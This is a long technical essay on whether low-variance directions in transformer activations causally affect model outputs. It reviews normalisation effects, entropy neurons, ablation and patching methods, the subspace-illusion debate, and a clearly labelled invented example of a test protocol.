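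The method was tested on a simulated jet of fluid with 100,000 state variables. In a similar test that Rowley presented, which kept 40 dimensions, PCA reconstructed the flow best, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do, but its forecasts were no better than those of a model that discarded everything. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) recommends the method for systems in which instabilities briefly push the state far from its usual range.

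### Transient growth

Rowley's three-state system shows transient growth, in which a small disturbance grows before it decays. It can happen even when every eigenvalue of the system points to decay. Consider a step that maps (a, b) to (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so in the long run everything shrinks. But a disturbance that starts as (0, 1) goes through these values:

(0, 1) → (10, 0.5) → (10, 0.25) → (7.5, 0.125) → (5, 0.0625) → …

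The disturbance grows tenfold in length before it shrinks. Such growth requires a non-normal matrix, one whose eigenvectors are not all at right angles. If they were, the disturbance would halve at every step. In the example, the small coordinate b makes a grow and is almost gone by the time a is large. An analyst who measured energy at the third step would find 99.9% of it in a and might never look at b.

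In a language model, the steps are layers. The comparison is loose because each layer applies a different nonlinear function and there are only a few dozen layers, so long-run decay has little meaning. But a small component in one layer can still control a large one in a later layer.

Disturbances do grow in practice. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) rotated the activations of Pythia-410M in random directions at layers 8 to 15. The length of the displacement grew from 35.9 at layer 15 to 123.8 at layer 23, with no further rotations. Part of this growth may be ordinary, since activations tend to lengthen with depth. Vardhan and Teja also did not check whether natural text uses the amplified directions.

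### Normalisation and attention

Normalisation helps to explain why a transformer responds weakly to its own dominant component. Apart from a constant factor, the change in RMSNorm's output for a small change in h is

(change in h, minus the part of it along h) / ‖h‖

If one component is much larger than the rest, h points almost entirely along it, so changing that component mostly changes h's length, which normalisation then removes. For example, raising the first coordinate of (100, 1) by 1 changes the normalised second coordinate by about 0.0001, while raising the second coordinate by 1 changes it by about 0.01. Quemy measured low sensitivity along the top-variance directions in GPT-2, which fits this account.

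As the dominant component grows, dividing by the norm ‖h‖ shrinks the small components but preserves their ratios to one another. If they shrink to a tenth of their size, the next block can restore them with weights ten times larger. The learned weights in the normalisation step can also suppress the dominant coordinate, as they did in Qiu and colleagues' model.

Delisle and Tan found that in Pythia-160M, the first principal component held 92.7% of the stream's variance after layer 3 and 64% after the last layer, but only 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it never held much more than 5%. The readout therefore works on a stream whose variance is spread far more evenly across components than in the raw stream. Much of the change probably comes from the first token, because normalisation shrinks its enormous vector to the same size as the others.

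Attention can pick out a small component more sharply because each head multiplies the residual stream by matrices that keep only a few dimensions. A direction that these matrices discard cannot directly affect the head's scores, however much energy it has. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses these matrices to rank directions by how strongly the network's weights read from and write to them, and needs no activations to do so.

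The softmax over scores then discards whatever the earlier tokens have in common. Suppose two earlier tokens both have the value 100 along one direction, and have 0.5 and −0.5 along another, which the head multiplies by 4. The shared 100 adds the same amount to both scores and cancels. The small component makes the scores differ by 4, so the first token gets 98% of the attention. The head then copies information mostly from that token, and this information can be far larger than the component that determined the attention.

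### Entropy neurons

A component can also affect the output through directions to which the readout gives little weight. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in the last feed-forward block that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on which logits rise or fall. In GPT-2 small, these neurons, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely into about a dozen of the 768 dimensions, where the readout's weights are close to zero.

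A low-energy component can affect the output through the final normalisation. If it adds length to the activation vector along a direction with little direct effect on the logits, the normalisation step divides the whole vector by a larger number, which moves all the logits closer together. The ranking of tokens hardly changes, but the model becomes less confident. For example, if two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98%. Halving both logits reduces that to 88%.

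To confirm that entropy neurons act through the normalisation scale, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the scale held at its original value. Holding the scale removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

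Later work supports the mechanism but narrows its role. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the top three such neurons from versions of GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm, and concluded that these neurons act through the normalisation scale. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some learned features aligned with the unread directions strongly shift the model's confidence, while others have a negligible effect. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), base models and their fine-tuned versions share most of their entropy neurons, so these neurons cannot explain why the two differ in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether these neurons are linked to copying from the prompt, because the attention heads that continue repeated text also influence them.

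Entropy neurons show that the readout weights alone don't reveal how sensitive the output is to a component, but they are a poor example of a low-energy component deciding an answer. Halving the logits by adding a component the readout ignores requires doubling the vector's length, which leaves that component with three quarters of the energy. Even a 1% reduction needs about 2% of the energy, if nothing lay along that direction before. Entropy neurons also mainly change the model's confidence rather than its choice of token.

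### Direction and length

If the prediction depends on an activation's direction and not its length, a small component can have an effect out of proportion to its energy. Adding a component of length 10 at right angles to a vector of length 100 increases the length by only 0.5% but turns the vector by 5.7 degrees, although the component holds 1% of the energy.

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested the direction and length of activations separately. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B 144 problems of the form "three months from May is". At each layer, they replaced the direction of the final token's activation with the average direction for a different answer and kept its length. In roughly the last third of the layers, this moved the models' preference toward the new answer. Changing only the length,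 to match the average for the other answer, failed to do this at any layer.

The length test may have been weak. If activations for different months have similar average lengths, rescaling from one to the other changes little. Changing direction alone was also not always enough. For the starting month's token, adding a difference of averages worked in the early layers, but changing only the direction did not work at any layer. Haim and McNamee point out that they studied a single class of tasks.

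To control for size, Vardhan and Teja compared rotations and rescalings that moved activations the same distance. In Pythia-410M, whose activations had lengths of about 15 to 25, a rotation that moved them by 1 unit raised the loss by 0.368, while a rescaling of the same size raised it by 0.009. Rescaling did more damage on subject–verb agreement, where a distance of 5 cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, compared with 87.9% for rotation. Models with RMSNorm showed different patterns. Length can therefore matter for some tasks, probably because what later blocks add has less relative weight when the vector is longer. The random rotations also spread over all directions, so they do not show that the low-energy ones in particular hold the answer.

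### Stable regions

The first-order argument assumes that the output responds smoothly to small changes, but trained transformers often don't behave that way. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the final-token activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer and replaced A with A + α(B − A), gradually raising α from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the output barely changed while α was close to 0 or 1, in what they call stable regions, and jumped somewhere in between. The jumps grew sharper with training and with model size, up to 7 billion parameters, while the output of models with random weights changed almost linearly with α. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

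This is a serious problem for the argument because the gradient is close to zero deep inside a stable region, so the product of variance and squared sensitivity is small for nearly every component. A component too small to carry the activation across a boundary would leave the output almost unchanged. The regions could even exist to cancel small components. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) explains that a model with more features than dimensions needs some way to remove the interference between those features.

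Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give the idea further support in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, they found zones around natural activations in which later layers pull nearby points together, with barriers between the zones. They also generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. Pairs of artificial activations usually had no barrier between them, and barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The layers therefore respond to some structure that covariance doesn't capture, which counts against any ranking of components that relies on variances and average gradients.

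But a small component can matter even when the response is flat around an activation, because it may have determined which region the activation is in. Suppose a component is 0.5 for half the inputs and −0.5 for the rest, and the output is 10 when the component is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gradient is zero at every input, yet the component completely determines the output. This could not happen with Gaussian inputs, because some would fall on the boundary, where the gradient is large. But real activations can form separate clusters, and then gradients measured at the data points underestimate the component's effect, which swapping 0.5 for −0.5 would reveal.

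The blending experiments don't distinguish these cases. Moving from A to B changes all components, large and small, in proportion, so a jump does not show which component crossed the boundary. The flat stretches also don't always appear. In the smallest Qwen2 model, prompts that differed only in a similar last word, such as "mist" and "dust", gave a nearly straight-line response, and many tasks depend on distinctions that fine.

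The apparent effect of a small change also depends on how it is measured. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to track how far the predicted probabilities move. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its curve starts flat even if the logits respond linearly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) mainly uses the distance between later activations instead, because KL curves tend to obscure the shape of the plateaus.

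The regions are also not equally flat in all directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations in an early layer, mostly in Gemma-2-9B, and measured how far they had to rotate them before the later layers responded strongly. They mention that sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. By the first-order formula, a 70-fold difference in sensitivity would offset a 4,900-fold difference in variance, but the formula assumes infinitesimal changes, and these rotations were larger.

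They also compared pairs of directions with their mixtures. Six models were more sensitive to directions for concepts such as gender or wealth than to mixtures of them. Top principal components and random directions showed no such difference. The effect is modest, since the average fitted exponent of 2.42 implies that an equal mixture of two concept directions needs a push only about 6% larger than either direction alone, after adjusting for their separate sensitivities. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the plateaus might reflect general robustness instead of error correction.

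The objection is also weaker in later layers. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement, and Janiak and colleagues saw a smoother, though still clear, jump when they blended activations after the seventh layer instead of the first. After the last block, only normalisation and the readout remain, and both respond smoothly. There, a component's variance times the logit's squared sensitivity to it is a good guide to how much the component moves the logit. In early layers, a small component may have an effect only when the activation is near a boundary.

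## How can one test whether a small component matters causally?

A small component can in principle determine a model's output, but only an experiment can show whether a particular one does so in a trained model. The basic experiment is to change the component, leave everything else alone, and measure the output. The size of the change matters a great deal with small components, because an intervention can be too weak to have any effect or so strong that its effect doesn't reflect how the model normally works.

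### Why a probe is not enough

BERT predicts words from the text on both sides of them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared what probes could read from BERT's final layer with what BERT used to predict words. For each of six linguistic properties, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from what was left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In this set-up BERT could also see the words it was predicting, so the intact model was right 94% of the time.

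| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe identified phrase starts far more accurately than guessing would (59%), yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used it in earlier layers. The null result also depends on the set-up. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing the same information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

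The test in the last row has a different problem, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins the model whichever ones they are. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the properties. With the original method, removing grammatical relations cut accuracy to 8.7%, but removing random directions cut it to 4.7%, which leaves no evidence that BERT used the property. Mean projection, which uses class averages to find and remove only one direction per label, cut accuracy to 79.5%, against 94.0% for removing 41 random directions. This is evidence that BERT used the property, but the estimated loss in accuracy was 15 points instead of 85. The loss was 7 points with LEACE, a method designed to remove all linearly readable information about a property.

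### Removing a component or swapping it

Let P be the matrix that projects onto a subspace, so that Ph is the component of h in that subspace. Most interventions replace this component with that of a reference vector r:

h_new = h + P(r − h)

| Intervention | Reference vector r | Average squared change in h |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The component's energy |
| Mean ablation | The average activation μ | Its variance |
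| Resample ablation | The activation from another input, drawn at random | Twice its variance |
| Patching | The activation from a chosen input | Depends on the pair |

If zero ablation harms performance, the model depends on the component being near its usual value. That value could be constant across inputs, as with the massive activations, and so carry no task information. A null result is more informative, because it suggests that the model depends on neither the constant nor the variation at that point.

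Mean ablation replaces a component with its average, which removes the variation between inputs but keeps the constant part. If this harms performance, the model usually uses that variation, though the harm can also arise because the average is an unnatural value. For example, a component that is 0.5 on half of the inputs and −0.5 on the other half has an average of 0, which no input produces. If mean ablation does no harm, the model doesn't need the variation at that layer and token, but it may have a copy elsewhere.

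Resample ablation replaces the component's value with one from another real input, so a drop in performance shows that wrong information in the component makes the model's output worse. If performance doesn't change, either later layers don't use the component or the two values were too similar to matter. The resulting activation can still be unnatural, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that this eventually happens for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

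To isolate a subspace, one applies the formula to everything outside it. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses removal to test whether a subspace is necessary and isolation to test whether it is sufficient, with random subspaces of the same dimension as controls. If the model can still do the task after isolation, the subspace contains enough information for it. Failure is much less informative, because isolation may have removed constants that all of the model's computation needs.

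Normalisation makes it hard to test a small component in isolation. If a component of length 1 is part of a vector of length 100 and the experimenter sets the rest of the vector to zero, RMSNorm scales the component up to about 100 times its usual size. Setting the rest to its average instead mostly avoids this.

Patching works best with two prompts that differ only in the answer. Xu and colleagues corrupt part of a prompt, run the model on it, and put back the subspace component from the intact prompt. They then report how much of the lost log-probability of the correct answer returns:

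recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)

A successful patch is better evidence of task information than damage from an ablation, because we can predict which answer the patch should make more likely. Success shows that the component can carry the difference between the two prompts, given everything else in the context. If patching fails, the information may be elsewhere, or the model may need several components to change together.

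Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a more controlled swap to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters on a line. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, which preserves other information specific to the prompt. They also ablated the subspace and reported the loss separately for line breaks and other tokens, a simple way to check whether the effect is specific to line breaks. They caution that a subspace found this way may also contain unrelated features, which an ablation would remove too.

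### Rotating a component

A rotation changes a component without removing it. Let the columns of V be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and let z = Vᵀh be the coordinates of h within it. For a rotation matrix R,

h_new = h + V(Rz − z)

Rz has the same length as z, so replacing z with Rz preserves the lengths of both the component and the whole vector. For example, rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). If the output changes, the cause is the component's new direction within the subspace, not a change in length that normalisation spread to the rest of the vector. If the output doesn't change, later layers may ignore the subspace or use only the component's length. In a one-dimensional subspace, the only length-preserving change is to flip the sign.

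Rotating an activation preserves its length but can still push it far outside its usual range. If two directions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, a 90-degree rotation moves a typical value of 1 onto the second direction, where it is 100 standard deviations from the mean. Rotating only among directions of similar variance avoids this. A component with a large average should also be rotated around that average, because rotating around zero would change the average too.

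### Searching for a subspace

All of these methods need a subspace to start from. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one. For a single direction v of length one, it patches from a second prompt's activation h′:

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

It then adjusts v by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, until the model gives the answer that matches the changed variable. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new examples on which the patched model gives that answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the score relies on the assumption that separate variables occupy separate activations, which may not hold in real networks.

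A high score shows that the direction can control the answer. Whether the model normally uses it is a further question.

A low score may mean that the search covered too small a part of the model. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 for a signal about the order of two names. Their accuracy was about 48% in the output of one attention block but 0% in each of its heads alone. An analyst who tested only the individual heads would have concluded that none of them mattered.

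### Too weak, too strong, or repaired

The usual control for an ablation is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. In a stream with d dimensions, a random k-dimensional subspace holds k/d of the variance on average. Suppose a 10-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream holds 0.01% of the variance. A random one holds about 0.24%, so the control removes 24 times as much. If ablating each does equal damage, the small subspace has a far larger effect per unit of variance. If neither ablation does any damage, the intervention may have been too weak to show an effect. A fair control also needs directions with about the same variance as the ones being tested.

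Adding noise of a fixed size can overstate the importance of a small component. Noise of size 10 is a tenth of a standard deviation along a direction whose standard deviation is 100, but 100 standard deviations along one whose standard deviation is 0.1. A large effect in the second case shows how the model handles values that never occur in normal use. Grant and colleagues report that some published patching experiments have multiplied features by as much as 15. Measuring each shift in standard deviations of the component avoids this mismatch.

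Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation by compensating for it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work in which normally idle components became active after an ablation, making a component the model normally used look unimportant. One remedy is to repeat the ablation after each later block, in case one of them writes the information back. Another is to hold the outputs of later blocks at their original values and measure the effect again. If the effect grows, the later blocks had been compensating.

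### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe a way for patching to succeed through a direction that the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The signal passes through h₃. The first value varies with x, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output but is always 0, and so is dormant. Now patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the first two. The projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2. Their difference multiplied by v is (2, 2, 0), so

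h_new = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), output = 2·2 + 1 = 5

The output is exactly what a successful patch should produce, but h₃ hasn't changed. The difference between the prompts came from h₁, and the effect on the output came from h₂, which never has the value 2 on a natural input.

Patching tests of small components are especially sensitive to errors in the estimated direction. Suppose an analyst has found a low-variance direction, but the estimate leans towards a dominant one by 1% of its length. If two prompts differ by 100 along the dominant direction, a patch along the estimate adds 1 to the small component, which could be as much as that component naturally varies.

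Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model has to name Mary. They used DAS to find two directions that signal which name came first, one inside a feed-forward block and one in the residual stream. They measured how much patching reduced the gap between the two names' logits, with 100% meaning that the gap closed. They also split each direction into a part that later weights act on and a part that those weights map to zero. For the residual stream, the later weights were those of three attention heads known to perform the task.

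| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. The block maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, which they take as evidence that the model uses it.

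Wu and colleagues object to the term "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a correct representation will usually include an ignored part, and the test can reject it. Their example is the copying network, where the direction that carries the signal, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the readable part alone produces only 20% of the full effect, moving the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

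That figure depends on leaving the readable part shorter than length one. The test, as Makelov and colleagues describe it, patches the subspace that this part spans, which requires rescaling the part to length one, and the output then reaches 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this network rescaling removes the objection. The network is also a poor test case because it has a single output. The readable part of any direction therefore lies along the same line, so the illusory direction also passes the test.

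Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the evidence are stronger. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. The logit measure can show a large effect even when the answer stays the same: if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit gap has halved. Makelov and colleagues prefer this measure because several components often share a signal, and three that each closed half the gap would together change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably works for no other facts.

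Replacing the whole feed-forward activation had no helpful effect, which is harder to dismiss. The 46.7% therefore arose only when the learned direction's value came from one prompt and the rest of the activation came from the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block could hold two copies of the signal that normally cancel, but think it implausible that many blocks would.

### Hidden pathways since 2025

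Grant and colleagues extended this concern to other methods, finding that altered activations differed measurably from natural ones in published set-ups for mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and DAS. They consider the difference harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. In one small circuit, adding the difference between two class averages produced the expected answer only by activating a unit that no natural example of either class activates. Such a pathway undermines the claim that the model normally uses a direction, but not the claim that the direction can control the output.

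Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this problem by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a prompt about a person such as a king. When a planted pathway could push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on this task got most of their effect from the pathway.

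In a variant of the experiment, Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the top 32 principal components and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. In GPT-2 with the planted pathways, DAS still changed the pronoun in 12–26% of tests, and every success depended mainly on a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2, the same restricted search succeeded in 1.3% of tests. A search among low-variance directions can therefore succeed by finding a pathway that the model never uses. Because these pathways were planted, the experiment doesn't show how common natural ones are.

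One safeguard is to reject patched activations that lie far from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags any whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. This distance divides each component by its standard deviation, so it can reveal an unusual value in a small component that ordinary distance would miss. But it also grows with the number of dimensions. Under the given formula, a typical natural activation with 768 dimensions would score about 28, so the threshold needs rescaling. The library then labels a flagged activation "pernicious" if patching it has at least 10% of the original effect, but this label would also apply to an unusual activation that worked through the normal mechanism.

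Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations does not reliably distinguish genuine successes from successes through the wrong pathway. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because the wrong-pathway successes were closer to natural activations. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

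Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into the range they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove neurons outside their range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

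In the unmodified models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions. But it would have missed pathways made of unusual combinations, since it caught at most 2.6% of the planted ones. It also flagged 49 of 154 successes in Qwen2.5-7B when DAS was applied to the choice between singular and plural verbs without access to the top principal component. Liu and Chen treat these 49 cases only as candidates, because later layers may have reacted to the forcing itself.

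### A protocol, with an invented example

In this invented example, a model answers yes or no to questions such as "Is a bat a mammal?" The margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the other's, averages 3.0. The residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and a total variance of 10,000. Its projection onto a candidate direction b averages 0.8 when the answer is yes and −0.8 when it is no, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. If yes and no answers are equally common, the variance along b is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, or 0.01% of the total.

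The experimenters use 400 prompts to find the direction b and pick the layer, then test on 200 separate prompts with different animals and wording. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when its training data contain few names, and trying many layers and directions has a similar effect. The experimenters also remove any part of b that lies along the top principal components, so that a patch cannot transfer the much larger values along those components.

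The test compares b with two sets of controls. The first is 20 directions orthogonal to b, built from principal components whose variance is also about 1. These match b in both rank and variance, so the same shift is equally large relative to their natural variation. The second is 20 random directions, which match b only in rank and have an average variance of 10. The test also applies shifts of the same size to an unrelated task, the choice between "is" and "are", where the margin is 4.0.

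| Change | Fall in mammal margin | Fall in "is/are" margin |
|---|---|---|
| Replace b with its average | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Swap b between a yes and a no prompt | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| Same shift along each of 20 matched directions | 0.1 on average, 0.3 at most | 0.03 |
| Replace each of 20 random directions with its average | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Swap a direction found in the same way for "is/are" | 0.05 | 1.9 |

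Replacing b with its average removes 40% of the mammal margin. If b were no different from the matched directions, it would have the largest effect of the 21 only about 5% of the time. The swap closes 80% of the gap but leaves a margin of 0.6, so many answers stay the same. An experimenter should report both the change in margin and the number of changed answers, because the answers alone would understate b's effect and the margin alone might suggest that b determines the answer by itself.

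The experiment should vary the size of the shift. Shifts of a quarter, half, one and two times the full swap lower the margin by 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8. The largest moves b on a typical yes prompt from 0.8 to −2.4, which is 2.7 standard deviations below the average no prompt, so the conclusion should rest on the smaller shifts. If the margin had fallen only at the double swap, the experiment would have shown how the model reacts to unusual values of b, but little about what b normally does.

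Later layers can compensate for a change to b, so the experimenters replace b with its average while holding the outputs of later blocks at their original values. The margin then falls by 1.6 instead of 1.2, which means the later blocks had restored 0.4. The experimenters also repeat the swap with later neurons restricted to the range they have on natural "no" prompts. If most of the swap's effect of 2.4 disappeared, they would suspect a hidden pathway.

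**Testing an unrelated task helps separate specific effects from general damage.** The change to b barely affects "is/are", and the direction found for "is/are" barely affects the mammal task. The second result is needed because the "is/are" task might have been hard to disturb. If replacing b had lowered the "is/are" margin by 1.6, also 40%, the model would be using b for something both tasks need. One unrelated task is not enough to establish that b is specific to mammals. Asking whether a bat is a bird would show whether b encodes the category or only the upcoming "yes".

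A report of a null result should state how large an effect the result rules out. If the effect of replacing b on the margin varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, testing 200 independent prompts gives a standard error of 1/√200, or about 0.07. An average effect near zero would then rule out an average fall in the margin of more than about 0.14, or two standard errors, but only for the layer, token and size of change tested. The experimenters should also apply a shift of the same size along the direction to which the margin is most sensitive. If that shift has no effect either, the test was too weak to support a conclusion about b.

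## Does task information lie in the low-variance directions?

Some task information lies outside the highest-variance directions, but whether a direction counts as low-variance depends on the inputs. Studies of a particular task usually measure variance across prompts for that task, and differences in the answer may account for much of that variance. The most striking result about low-variance directions comes from general text and doesn't concern a specific task.

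### Keeping only the top components of GPT-2

The GPT-2 experiment described earlier kept only the top 64 principal components in blocks 3 to 8. Samuel Salfati's *Variance Is Not Importance* also reports results for 8 and 256 components, all on Wikipedia text.

| Components kept, out of 768 | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
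| 768 | 100% | 47 |

With 256 components, GPT-2 loses about 0.1% of the variance and its perplexity triples, so predicting general text seems to depend on something in that last 0.1%. Salfati used only 16 passages for most evaluations and recommends at least 1,000 for practical use, but sampling error is unlikely to explain differences this large. How much the model depends on small components at any one layer is less clear.

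The rise in perplexity from 47 to 145 is harder to interpret because errors compound over six consecutive blocks. If each projection added the same amount to the loss, each would multiply perplexity by the sixth root of 145/47, or 1.21, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A single projection onto 256 components would then raise perplexity from 47 to about 57. The real split is probably uneven, because every block after the first receives activations that earlier projections have distorted. When Salfati replaced whole blocks with linear approximations, one after another, the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over five blocks.

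The variance shares may also be a poor measure of how much is removed from ordinary tokens. Salfati's calibration data consisted of 32 passages of 256 tokens each. If the first token of each passage had a vector 50 times as long as the others, as can happen with massive activations, those 32 tokens would dominate the total. Counting an ordinary token's squared length as 1, they would contribute 32 × 2,500 = 80,000, and the other 8,160 tokens would contribute 8,160. Discarding 5% of the total, or 4,408, could then remove more than half of the ordinary tokens' contribution. Salfati found that two directions held 90% of the variance after block 3, and a few extreme tokens would produce this pattern. Repeating the experiment without the first tokens would show how much of the damage comes from removing truly small components.

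Salfati explains importance as variance times sensitivity, and reports that sensitivity is about equal along all 768 directions. If so, the two directions with 90% of the variance also have 90% of the importance, and keeping 64 components should preserve about 99% of it. His conclusion that importance is spread broadly, with "no safe directions to discard", therefore does not follow. The perplexities do support a broad spread, so the problem is more likely to be in the sensitivity estimate. He added random noise along each direction and averaged the change in the next token's log-probability. The noise is as often positive as negative, so if he kept the signs of the changes when averaging, first-order effects would cancel and unequal sensitivities could look equal. Quemy's finding that GPT-2 is less sensitive along its top directions fits the perplexities better.

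Another comparison used Mistral 7B and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in two sets of activations whose values correlate most strongly. The 128 directions after block 15 that best predicted the last block's output overlapped by 4% with the top 128 principal components. Salfati describes the two sets as 96% uncorrelated, but two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream would overlap by 128/4,096, or 3%, on the usual measure. The predictive directions therefore seem unrelated to the high-variance ones, but this doesn't mean they lie among the low-variance ones. CCA also doesn't inherently favor high-variance directions, because correlation ignores scale.

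The principal components were also reasonably good predictors. The CCA directions had a 23% higher R², and if that is a relative difference, the principal components' R² was about four fifths as high.

Salfati works at fraQtl AI Research, which develops compression methods, and argues in a companion paper for keeping every direction at lower precision instead of discarding some. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though even a perfect one would not settle whether the low-variance directions carry task information.

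### Variance over which inputs?

Suppose a component is 1 for positive film reviews and −1 for negative ones. Over a balanced set of reviews, its variance is 1. If all other components together also have a variance of 1, this component accounts for half of the total variance. In a mixed collection where one text in ten is a review and the component is zero for everything else, its variance falls to 0.1. If the other components have a total variance of 99.9 over this collection, its share falls to 0.1%.

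Both shares are correct. The first matters to an analyst who already knows the task and wants to find the component. The second shows how easily an analysis of general text would miss it. The truth directions described earlier show how much the figure can vary in real models.

A study of line breaks shows that it can be hard to tell which variance a percentage refers to. In text with a fixed line width, a model must track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku after layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, which form a twisting curve within those six dimensions.

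That 95% is not a share of the model's total activation variance, which splits into two parts:

total variance = variance among the averages + average variance around them

The second part includes the effects of words, topics and grammar, which averaging mostly removes. If the averages accounted for 1% of the total variance, the differences between counts that the six components capture would make up 0.95% of the total. If the averages accounted for 20%, they would make up 19%. So the 95% figure shows that the count occupies few dimensions, but it does not show that those dimensions have low variance.

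The causal evidence is stronger. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the component in this subspace at a single early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break, which is good evidence that the subspace is used for this task.

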